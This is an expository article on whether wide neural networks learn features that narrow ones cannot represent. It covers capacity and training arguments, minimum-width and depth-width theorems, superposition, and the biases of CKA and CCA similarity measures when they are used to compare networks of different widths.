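# Whether wide neural networks learn features that narrow networks cannot represent

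## What it means for a narrow network to lack a feature

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons, and the width of a layer is the number of neurons in it. Widening every layer of a network usually improves its performance on images or text that were not in its training data. The extra neurons may compute something about the input that no narrower network computes, or they may just supply more or cleaner copies of what a narrower network already computes. One way to tell is to pool many narrow networks and compare the pool with one wide network. A large enough pool should match the wide network if width only adds copies, but a gap should remain if width adds new features.

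Before anyone can run that test, "feature" and "cannot represent" need fixed meanings. Papers in this area use both loosely.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a program looks at night-time photographs of cars and has already extracted two numbers. The number x₁ is 1 if the left headlight is lit and 0 if it is dark, and x₂ does the same for the right headlight. The program should flag every car with exactly one working headlight. Two hidden neurons are enough, and a set of University of Notre Dame course notes, *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), gives suitable weights:

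h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Headlights (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function, here max(0, ·), called ReLU. The result is the neuron's activation. Larger networks repeat this hidden step many times. The last step, the readout, is only a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. In *From Horner's rule to neural networks*, Pareschi (2026) writes the activations of layer k as z_k = σ(W_k z_{k−1} + b_k), with weights W_k, biases b_k and nonlinear function σ. The width of layer k is the length of the vector z_k. For a transformer, the design behind current language models, width means the size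 of the hidden state, the vector that passes from layer to layer.

A feature is a function of the input that a trained network computes internally. One neuron's activation counts: h₂ is 1 only when both headlights are lit. A direction counts too, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the activations in one layer. In the table, h₁ − h₂ is 1 whenever at least one headlight is lit, although neither neuron carries that fact alone. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on how networks lose old skills while learning new ones, uses the word in this directional sense. (A layer can even hold more directions than it has neurons, overlapping and seldom active together, an arrangement called superposition.)

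The feature map is the function from an input to the full list of activations. Here it takes (1, 1) to (2, 1), and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0). The linear span of a set of features is the set of all their weighted sums, usually with a constant allowed. The span of h₁ and h₂ includes "both lit", "at least one lit" and "exactly one lit". It does not include "left headlight lit", because the two cars with only one headlight lit produce identical activations.

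In that last case the information is gone. More often it survives in a form that no weighted sum can extract. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the same file. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from it. The paper uses linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a network's frozen features. A linear probe can pick out the car with one headlight from h₁ and h₂, but not from x₁ and x₂.

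Most comparisons between wide and narrow networks compare the spans of their features, since the readout can use only weighted sums of features. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024) examine whether pooled narrow networks can match a wide one, and they call the linear span of a trained network's features its expressivity. Elsewhere the word usually means the set of functions that an architecture can compute under any choice of weights. A theorem about expressivity in the usual sense can therefore be compatible with an experiment measuring spans that seems to contradict it.

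### What training does to features

Two training runs of the same network design can differ in their seed, which is the random choice of initial weights and data order. Networks trained with different seeds generally learn different features, so a wide and a narrow network would differ somewhat even if width had no effect. Comparing two wide networks trained with different seeds shows how much difference to expect from chance.

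How far the hidden features move during training varies a great deal. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name lazy training to one extreme, in which the network f stays close to its linearisation around the initial weights w₀ for the whole run:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + Df(w₀)(w − w₀)

Here Df(w₀) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, taken at the start of training. The trained function is the initial function plus a weighted sum of fixed functions, one for each network weight, determined by the random initialization. Training sets only the coefficients, as in fitting a polynomial whose powers of x are given in advance. Such a network acts as a kernel method, an older technique that compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. In feature learning, the hidden features change substantially to suit the task,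 so the span of functions available to the readout also changes.

Very wide networks are not always lazy. Chizat and colleagues trace laziness to the scale of the model's output, which often changes with width but need not. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives a single setting that moves wide networks from lazy training to full feature learning. At the feature-learning end is the maximal update parameterisation (μP), a rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width.

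In the lazy regime with one hidden layer, every neuron stays near its random initialization, so a pool of narrow networks contains the same sort of neurons as a wide one. If a wide network has features of a different kind, they must come from feature learning or from how several layers build on one another.

### Three claims under one phrase

The claim that a narrow network cannot represent a feature may be about capacity, training or pooling. The headlight detector is small enough to illustrate all three.

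A narrow network can lack the **capacity** for a feature, meaning that no setting of its weights computes it. With a single hidden neuron, the program's output is a · max(0, s) + c, where s is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ plus a bias. Because s is linear, its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). To separate the cars with exactly one working headlight from the rest, max(0, s) would have to equal p at both points in one pair and a smaller number q at both points in the other. The values of s would then add up to 2p on the first pair and at most 2q on the second, which contradicts the equal sums. So no amount of training can make one hidden neuron enough to detect cars with exactly one working headlight.

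Showing that a narrow network cannot represent a feature requires a mathematical argument that covers every possible setting of the weights. Failed training runs are not enough, however many there are, because they test only some of those settings. The claim is false if even one narrow network computes the feature.

A narrow network can lack a feature because training does not find it, even though some setting of the weights computes it. Suppose the program has its two neurons back, and the second starts as max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 1). This neuron outputs zero for all four headlight combinations, and it still does after any small change to its weights. Such changes therefore don't affect the error, so training leaves the neuron dead. The program has only one working neuron and fails at a task that two could do.

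In real photographs, a classifier can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, an example from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020). Suppose a network comes to rely on wheels early in training. Once wheels are enough to sort most of the training photographs, the network can memorise the few that remain. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) summarises the hypothesis that too little data is then left for the network to learn other features. For this reason alone, a narrow network might lack a headlight detector even though it has plenty of capacity for one.

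Showing that a narrow network can represent a feature but does not learn it in ordinary training takes two pieces of evidence. The first is that narrow networks trained in the ordinary way miss the feature across many seeds. The second is that a narrow network can hold the feature, which researchers can show, for instance, by training one to copy the wide network's activations. If the copying also fails, it remains unclear whether a narrow network can represent the feature, because copying is itself a kind of training and may get stuck.

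**Pooling.** No single narrow network has the feature, but several of them together span it. Concatenation means placing the features of independently trained networks side by side as one larger set. Take one-neuron programs again and fit each to the headlight task by least squares. None can succeed, and the best that any of them can do is to single out one of the four headlight combinations and give the other three a common answer. All four choices leave the same error, so among programs that reach a best fit the seed decides which combination each one detects. If one program detects "both lit" and another detects "neither lit", the pair spans the missing feature:

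exactly one lit = 1 − (both lit) − (neither lit)

The result depends on which seeds are in the pool. A program that detects "both lit" and one that detects "only the left lit" do not together span the feature. On real photographs, one narrow network might rely on wheels, another on headlights and a third on windows. The number of these car parts in view is then a sum across the pool, though none of the three networks computes it.

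The natural test is to regress each feature of the wide network on the pooled features of the narrow networks. The share of variance left unexplained, averaged over features, is the feature span error. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, is a weaker test. For networks with a linear readout, this average is only one of many possible weighted sums of the pooled features, so an ensemble can fail where better weights on the same features would succeed.

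A failed regression means that these narrow networks, as trained, do not span the feature. A single narrow network might still compute it with different weights, so the failure does not establish a limit on capacity. If the regression succeeds, the feature may still be absent from every individual network in the pool.

### How many narrow networks make a fair pool

We learn very little from comparing one narrow network with one wide network. If the last hidden layer has 32 neurons in one network and 512 in the other, the narrow network's features span at most 32 dimensions, so they could not reproduce 512 independent features even if each of the 32 were perfect. The wide network has to be compared with a pool of narrow networks that matches it in size, usually measured by the total number of features or parameters (weights and biases).

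The width factor α is the narrow network's width divided by the wide network's. Each narrow network has a fraction α as many features as the wide network, so it takes about 1/α narrow networks to match the wide network's feature count. The number of parameters shrinks faster than the number of features because the weights between two hidden layers form a matrix whose dimensions are the widths of those layers. Scaling both widths by α multiplies the number of weights by α², so it takes about 1/α² narrow networks to match the wide network's parameter count.

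If the wide network has hidden layers of 512 neurons and α = 1/16, each narrow layer has 32 neurons, and 16 narrow networks have 16 × 32 = 512 features in total. A wide grid holds 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights and a narrow one holds 32 × 32 = 1,024, so matching the wide network's weights takes 256 narrow networks. Together they have 256 × 32 = 8,192 features, sixteen times as many as the wide network.

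In real designs, the number of networks needed is slightly below 1/α² because some grids of weights have one side that does not shrink. The first layer must still accept the whole image, and the readout must still produce a score for every class. At α = 1/16, Duzgun and colleagues need 254 networks for ResNet-18 and 251 for VGG-16, two standard image classifiers. For their small transformer at α = 1/8, they need 59 rather than the 64 predicted by the rule. In a network with only one hidden layer, every grid has a fixed side, so matching the features also roughly matches the parameters.

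The term "overparameterised" can be confusing here. Strictly, it means having more parameters than are needed to fit the training data. Pareschi shows that this happens even with polynomials. When there are more coefficients than data points, many curves pass through every point, and the fitting method determines which one results. Duzgun and colleagues instead use the word for the widest network in their comparison and call every scaled-down version underparameterised. But a half-width network keeps about a quarter of the parameters, which may still be more than enough to fit the data.

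Each way of matching favours one side. The pool of 16 has as many features as the wide network but only about a sixteenth of its parameters, because it lacks the connections between neurons in different narrow networks. Setting those connections to zero in a plain feed-forward wide network gives exactly the pool. The wide network could therefore compute everything the pool computes, and the open question is whether the pool could compute everything the wide network does. If the 16 networks fall short, the shortage of parameters may be the whole explanation. A shortfall with 250 networks is harder to explain away, because that pool has far more features.

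However, a regression on features pooled from 250 networks can succeed even when those features are unrelated to the target. If a researcher fits 8,192 pooled features to a target on 5,000 images, there are more coefficients than data points, so the regression can generally reproduce any target exactly on those images, even random numbers. The fit is therefore informative only on images that the regression did not use.

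## What theorems say a narrow network can compute

The simplest proof that a narrow network lacks the capacity for all of a wide network's features counts dimensions.

### How many features fit in one layer

A layer of n neurons supplies at most n linearly independent features, meaning features of which none is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. A linear readout therefore cannot recover n + 1 independent features exactly. The headlight program shows why for n = 2. Suppose its two neurons, a and b, supplied "left lit" (x₁), "right lit" (x₂) and "both lit" (x₁x₂) all at once:

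x₁ = p₁a + q₁b + r₁

x₂ = p₂a + q₂b + r₂

x₁x₂ = p₃a + q₃b + r₃

The pairs (p₁, q₁), (p₂, q₂) and (p₃, q₃) are three vectors in a plane, so they sum to zero when multiplied by some numbers c₁, c₂ and c₃ that are not all zero. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them cancels a and b, so c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₁x₂ has the same value for all four headlight combinations. That value is 0, because the expression is 0 when both headlights are dark. Lighting only the left headlight then gives c₁ = 0, lighting only the right gives c₂ = 0, and lighting both gives c₃ = 0, which contradicts the choice of multipliers.

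Any two of the three features do fit. One program can carry "left lit" and "both lit", another "right lit" and "both lit", and their concatenation spans all three. So this rank bound limits how many features one layer can offer at once, without naming any feature that a narrow network must lack. (Language models run into the same bound at their output layer, which has to score far more words than the hidden state has dimensions.)

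The bound is also much weaker once the hidden weights can adapt to a task. *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer. If the layer has fewer neurons than data points and its weights are frozen, there are labels that no readout can fit. If the hidden weights can change even slightly, a network with a smooth activation function can fit any labels exactly, provided its width is at least twice the number of data points divided by the number of inputs per data point. For 10,000 images of 1,000 pixels each, 20 neurons are enough.

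### Networks no wider than their input

A family of networks is a universal approximator if its members can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. Networks with one hidden layer have this property when the layer can be as wide as necessary. *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* (Hanin and Sellke, 2017) instead fixes the width and lets the depth grow. It proves that the smallest sufficient width for a plain ReLU network with d inputs and one output is d + 1. At width d, some continuous functions cannot be approximated as closely as desired, however deep the network is.

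In *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2020) measured the error averaged over inputs, whereas Hanin and Sellke had used the worst-case error. They found that the minimum width is the larger of d + 1 and the number of outputs. This formula can be too low for worst-case error. With one input and two outputs, it gives 2, but the true minimum is 3. The minimum width also depends on the activation function. In *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025) showed that a width equal to the larger of 2d + 1 and the number of outputs is always enough for ELU and SELU, two variants of ReLU.

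*Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) gives a geometric reason for the failure at width d. Suppose a network with two inputs has to separate a cluster of points from a ring of points around it. The boundary between the classes must be a closed loop, and Johnson proved that no number of hidden layers of width 2 can produce one.

The proof starts by adjusting the network very slightly, so that no layer flattens the plane onto a line and the flat half of ReLU has a gentle slope. No hidden layer then sends two points to the same place, so the layers together can only stretch and bend the plane. The readout is a weighted sum of the last two activations, so its boundary in the bent plane is a straight line. Undoing the bending cannot join the ends of that line, so the boundary in the original plane also runs off to infinity. Johnson shows that functions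 with such boundaries cannot converge on a function with a closed one, so the network before adjustment cannot have a closed boundary either.

Johnson also trained two small networks on the ring and its centre. The network with six hidden layers of width 2 learned a boundary that narrowed around the centre but stayed open. The one with a single hidden layer of width 3 learned a closed boundary, a rounded triangle formed from three lines. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) has since extended the lower bound of d + 1 to every continuous activation function that only rises or only falls.

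A minimum-width theorem that rules out a function for one narrow network does not rule it out for a pool of them. Johnson's successful network has only one hidden layer, so its three neurons are also a concatenation of three one-neuron networks, none of which could draw the loop alone. Any network with one hidden layer can be split this way, and such networks are universal approximators. The pool may have to be very large, because the hidden layer can need a number of neurons exponential in the number of inputs.

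We also learn little from these theorems about two networks on the same side of the threshold, which depends on the input and not on the wider network. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. Plain networks of width 512 and 8,192 would both fall short of universality on it, and the theorems don't establish whether the functions they miss matter for photographs. The thresholds disappear if every layer can receive the original input and feed the output directly. Hanin and Sellke point out that width 1 is then enough, because a single wide layer can be laid out as a column of one-neuron layers.

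### Paying for width with depth

Above the threshold, extra layers can make up for missing width. Lu, Pu and colleagues (2017), in *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks*, proved a lower limit on how many layers some functions require. For any k at least four larger than the number of inputs, some 3-layer network of width 2k² computes a function that networks of width k^1.5 and depth k + 2, with weights of bounded size, cannot approximate arbitrarily well. At k = 100, the 3-layer network has width 20,000, and the narrower networks have width 1,000 and 102 layers.

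Experiments by Lu and colleagues suggested that narrow networks do not need much more depth than this. They trained deeper, narrower networks to copy wide ones with random weights. In the largest case, with two inputs, the width fell from 50 to 34 while the depth rose from 3 to 7, and the mean squared error averaged 0.008 over 50 targets. That is a mild reduction in width, and they could not prove that the depth needed stays below exponential in general.

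Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a narrow network can approximate a wide network's output to any accuracy, on all but an arbitrarily small share of a bounded set of inputs. If the wide network has d inputs, L layers and width w, the narrow one has width 5d (or 10, if that is larger) and about L times as many parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its depth grows roughly as w²L².

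In this construction, the narrow network computes the wide network's neurons one at a time. It stores the activations of a whole layer, one after another, in the binary digits of a single number. To compute a neuron in the next layer, it extracts each activation from those digits, multiplies it by its weight and adds it to a running total. It then applies ReLU and stores the result in the digits of a new number.

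This construction needs weights that grow exponentially with w and L. Vardi and colleagues can keep all weights below 2, but the parameter count then rises by a further factor of about wL. They also give an exact version, with width 2(d + L − 1) and depth (2w)^(L−1) + 2. To copy a network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons, the exact version would need only 24 neurons per layer but more than a million layers.

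Every feature of a wide network is the output of a smaller network that stops at that feature, so a network slightly wider than its input can approximate any one feature if it is deep enough. This doesn't make all the features available to a linear readout. The narrow network stores the wide layer's activations in the digits of one number, and a linear probe can't read them there, just as a person can't see the lion in Alain and Bengio's hexadecimal dump of an image. The result also doesn't cover narrow networks of fixed depth, such as those Duzgun and colleagues make by shrinking only the width of a standard design.

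### Storing more features than neurons

The rank bound assumes exact recovery by a linear readout. If a nonlinear step follows the readout and few features are active at a time, a layer can hold more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small model in which this superposition is easy to see. The input x lists the activations of N features. Each xᵢ is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The model squeezes the list into n numbers, with n < N, and then tries to restore it:

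h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and column i of W is the direction that stores it. Giving a feature a direction reduces that feature's error, but overlapping directions cause interference, because one active feature makes others look slightly active. Without the ReLU, interference always adds more error than storing an extra feature removes, so the model keeps the n most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active.

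The smallest case has two features and one number, h, to store them in. The model can drop feature 2 and always output its average, or it can store both features in h with opposite signs, so that h = x₁ − x₂, x′₁ = max(0, h) and x′₂ = max(0, −h). If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, the second option recovers both exactly. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and each is off by 0.5. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two activations.

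Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active. The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/6, so overlapping costs p²(I₁ + I₂)/6. Dropping feature 2 costs I₂(p/3 − p²/4). With both importances set to 1, the losses are:

| Chance that a feature is active | Drop feature 2 | Overlap both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

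Overlapping is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, p has to be below 16%. Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each combination of sparsity and importance, and found similarly sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, overlapping it with the first and giving it the whole dimension. With five features of varying importance in two dimensions, the model stored only the two most important when the data was dense. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon.

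In this model, with many equally important features at a fixed sparsity, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features learned. A pool of narrow models could make up the difference only if they dropped different features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) covers equally important features and describes a phase in which they overlap and the model still drops some. The task gives no reason to drop one feature rather than another, so different seeds could drop different ones and a pool could cover them all. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), features differ in frequency and the more frequent ones tend to be better represented, so pooled models would tend to share the same gaps. In the same experiments, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changed the degree of superposition at a given width.

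### Computing new features in superposition

The toy model above is given its features, but a real layer also has to compute new ones. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni and colleagues (2024) studied a task called universal AND, in which one layer receives d on/off features and has to make the AND of every pair available to a linear readout. A layer can do this exactly with d(d − 1)/2 neurons, one per pair, each computing max(0, xᵢ + xⱼ − 1). Their construction instead shares neurons among pairs and spreads each AND across many neurons.

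The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the width required for d inputs grows no faster than log⁸ d / ε² if only a few inputs are active at once and the readout may be off by ε. If the inputs are in superposition, the required width grows roughly as √d / ε². Both results are for very large d. Leaving aside ε and constant factors, the first formula gives about 5 million neurons at d = 1,000, which is ten times the number of pairs of inputs, so using one neuron per pair would take fewer neurons. At d = 1 million, it gives about 1.3 billion neurons for 500 billion pairs.

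Such features may not need a trained hidden layer. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy model of universal AND developed a similar pattern of readout weights even when its first layer was frozen at random values. If so, a pool of narrow layers should do as well as one wide layer, as in lazy training.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved lower bounds on network size. For a broad class of tasks, including permutations and pairwise logic, computing M features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(M log M) neurons and M log M parameters. The parameter bound is plausible because M items have M! possible orderings, and the weights need about M log₂ M bits to specify one of them. Universal AND can use fewer neurons because it is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which task to compute. Adler and Shavit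 also require the inputs, neurons and outputs all to be in superposition.

The parameter bound affects which pool of narrow networks makes a fair comparison. If the wide network is close to the bound, a pool that matches it only in feature count has too few parameters to compute all of the wide network's features, however it is trained. This argument doesn't apply to a pool with as many parameters as the wide network.

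Training may not find any of these solutions. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training learns the wide, shallow form of a function more easily than the narrow, deep one. Zhang and colleagues prove that their 20-neuron solution exists, but not that gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches it. Elhage and colleagues trained their models, but they supplied the true features as inputs, so training only had to decide which ones to keep. A narrow image classifier must first discover its features from pixels.

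## Similarity measures applied to wide and narrow networks

A layer of 32 neurons and a layer of 512 can't be matched neuron by neuron, but researchers can show both networks the same n images. Each layer's activations then form a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. Researchers subtract each column's average from its entries. A similarity measure turns the two resulting tables, X with p₁ columns and Y with p₂ columns, into one number, usually between 0 and 1.

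### Comparing layers of different sizes

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares features by finding the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the images. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Since CCA allows any weighted sums, the score depends only on the spans of X's and Y's columns.

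This makes CCA useless once a layer has as many independent features as there are images, since weighted sums can then fit anything. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a measure of this kind gives every such layer the same score. They recommended centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. It also equals the sum, over every pair of images, of their similarity in one layer times their similarity in the other. Two layers therefore score 1 if they give the same pattern of similarities between images, apart from overall scale.

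The headlight program is small enough to compute by hand. Let a wide layer contain both of its neurons, h₁ and h₂, and let a narrow layer contain only h₁. After subtracting the averages, the columns are:

| Headlights (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | −0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 |

The dot product of h₁ with itself is 2, of h₁ with h₂ is 1, and of h₂ with itself is 0.75. The numerator of CKA is 2² + 1² = 5. The narrow layer contributes a factor of 2 to the denominator, and the wide layer contributes a factor of √(2² + 1² + 1² + 0.75²) ≈ 2.56. CKA is therefore 5 / (2 × 2.56) ≈ 0.98.

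Yet the narrow layer can't do the task, which requires two hidden neurons. CCA doesn't detect this either. It gives a perfect score of 1 because the narrow layer's only feature is also in the wide layer.

A low score can be just as misleading. Suppose a later layer in another network carries h₁ and 10 × (h₁ − 2h₂). This layer has the same span as h₁ and h₂, so a linear readout can compute the same functions from either, and CCA is 1. But its CKA with the original pair is 0.12, because one direction varies much more than the other. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites work in which Davari and colleagues changed CKA at will without changing what a trained network does.

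Both failures come from how CKA weights directions. The principal components of a layer are uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the components of the two layers, each scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be proportional to the variances along them. Kornblith and colleagues show that:

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

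If a feature shared by two layers has a hundredth of the variance of the main component in each, it adds only a ten-thousandth as much as that component to the numerator of CKA. Removing it from one layer would hardly change the score, even if the network needed it to recognise a rare kind of image.

Kornblith and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the networks agreed mainly along their highest-variance directions. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 neurons, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. High CKA in that layer may reflect little more than both networks' ability to separate the ten classes.

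CKA became popular because it did well on a simple test of matching layers between networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer network with different seeds and checked whether each layer's closest match in another copy was the layer at the same depth. This was true in 99.3% of cases with CKA, 45.4% with linear regression and at most 15.1% with the versions of CCA they tried. But for transformers trained to translate English into German, CCA often did as well as CKA or better.

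### Wider networks agree more across seeds

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) tested whether width affects how similar networks with different seeds become. They trained groups of five image classifiers with eleven convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, multiplying every layer's width by a factor between 0.25 and 7. They compared the last convolutional layer within each group, using a version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity.

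The wider networks were much more similar to one another. Across pairs of networks, the CCA distance (one minus the similarity) had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy. Width changed both, so the correlation does not establish that similarity itself improves accuracy.

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the width comparison with CKA. They trained ten networks at each width and compared them on the CIFAR-10 test images. Similarity approached 1 as width increased, and early layers reached high similarity with fewer channels than later layers did.

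These results fit two explanations. Wide networks may share features that narrow networks never learn, or each narrow network may learn a different part of a common set of features, while a wide network learns most of the set. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a pool of narrow networks, but both sweeps compared networks only in pairs.

Agreement can even rise with width when all the networks draw on exactly the same features. Suppose every neuron, in every network, is an independent random draw from one population whose activity is spread evenly over D directions. With plenty of images, the CKA of two layers with p neurons each is then roughly p / (p + D + 1). If D = 50, two layers of 32 neurons score about 0.39 and two layers of 512 score about 0.91. Sixteen of the narrow layers side by side would be statistically indistinguishable from one wide layer. (This resembles lazy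 training with one hidden layer, where kernels converge as width grows.)

Morcos and colleagues controlled for the number of filters by sampling 128 from the last layer at every width. This was the entire layer at the smallest width and 128 of 3,584 filters at the largest. If all the filters came from one population, samples of equal size should agree equally well at every width. They agreed better in wider networks, so something besides the number of filters changed. This doesn't have to mean that new features appeared, since wider networks might devote more of their filters to separating the ten classes.

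One result in Kornblith and colleagues' sweep also conflicts with the simple account that narrow layers are just small samples from the wide network's population. Networks were generally more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network, but the account predicts the opposite. In the example with D = 50, a layer of 32 neurons would score about 0.59 against a layer of 512, compared with 0.39 against another layer of 32. So narrow networks seem to have something in common that the widest one lacks or weights differently. CKA can't distinguish these possibilities, because it also drops when two layers contain the same features with different variances.

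### How extra features inflate the scores

Two layers filled with unrelated random numbers should have a similarity of zero, but ordinary CKA is above zero and rises with width. Murphy and colleagues give an approximation for its chance level. For two random layers with P features each, measured on N images, it simplifies to P / (P + N + 1):

| Features per layer | Chance CKA, 1,000 images | Chance CKA, 10,000 images |
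|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 512 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The inflation comes from comparing each image with itself. An image's dot product with itself is a sum of squares, so it is positive in both layers and grows as features are added. Debiased CKA leaves out these self-comparisons and adjusts the averaging to match. Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA climbed with the number of columns, while the debiased version stayed near zero. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the features raised ordinary CKA.

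This inflation also occurs when the layers really are similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, consider two layers that share a signal but also contain independent noise. If the number of images is fixed, ordinary CKA tends to 1 as width grows, however weak the shared signal is.

Their correction works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the rows of one table, which pairs each image with a random one, and compute the score again. They repeat this, usually for 200 shuffles, and choose a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the original score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ). Otherwise, it is zero. For example, a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.34 becomes 0.24.

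Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they grow, even when some are trained on images and others on text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, with between 0.19 and 8 features per image. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it, and the calibrated scores no longer rose systematically with model size.

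A measure based on neighbours had a much more stable correlation with ability, which stayed near 0.85. It counts how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, and its chance level here is about 1% at any width. As the models got larger, they became more alike in which items are close together, but not in the distances between them. These models differ in depth, design and training data as well as width, so the result does not isolate the effect of width.

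The finding that wider networks are more alike holds after controlling for feature count in one case, the last layer of Morcos and colleagues' networks. They compared equal samples of 128 filters, so a growing number of features could not have inflated the scores. Kornblith and colleagues' formula has no such correction, so some of the rise in their sweep could be inflation. There seems to be no published rerun of either sweep with debiased or calibrated scores, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Inflation does not explain why Kornblith and colleagues' narrow networks resembled each other more than they resembled the widest network, since it would have raised the scores against the widest network more.

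Debiasing for the number of images also leaves a bias from the number of neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that the denominator of debiased CKA is still biased when the neurons are a small sample from a larger population. The scores of 0.39 and 0.91 in the example with D = 50 assumed plenty of images, so dropping each image's comparison with itself would barely change them. This bias is not an error if the question is about one narrow layer, because its 32 neurons are all it has, but it may be one if the question is about a pool of narrow networks, from which those neurons may be only a sample.

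### The block structure in high-capacity networks

Widening networks does not always make their representations more similar. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNet image classifiers at up to ten times the normal width and measured similarity with a CKA estimator that corrects for the number of images. Widening a 14-layer network tenfold raised accuracy from 92.0% to 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.8% to 80.2% on CIFAR-100.

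Nguyen and colleagues first compared each layer of a network with every other layer. In wide or deep networks, many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations. They called this pattern the block structure, and it appears as a bright square on a chart of the similarity scores. It also appeared in narrower networks trained on less data, so it depends on a network's capacity relative to its training set, not on width alone.

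Inside the block, one principal component accounted for most of the variance, and each layer passed it on to the next. Removing that component from the activations nearly eliminated the block from the chart. Linear probes gained little accuracy from layer to layer inside the block. The researchers could also delete parts of the block in the network's middle stage with little loss of accuracy. The 2020 paper leaves open how the block arises during training.

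Nguyen and colleagues trained ten networks of each design. Each wide network they compared across seeds had a block, but the block's size and position varied, and the layers inside it were highly dissimilar between networks. Layers outside the block were more similar across seeds, and corresponding layers of different designs were also similar if neither network had a block.

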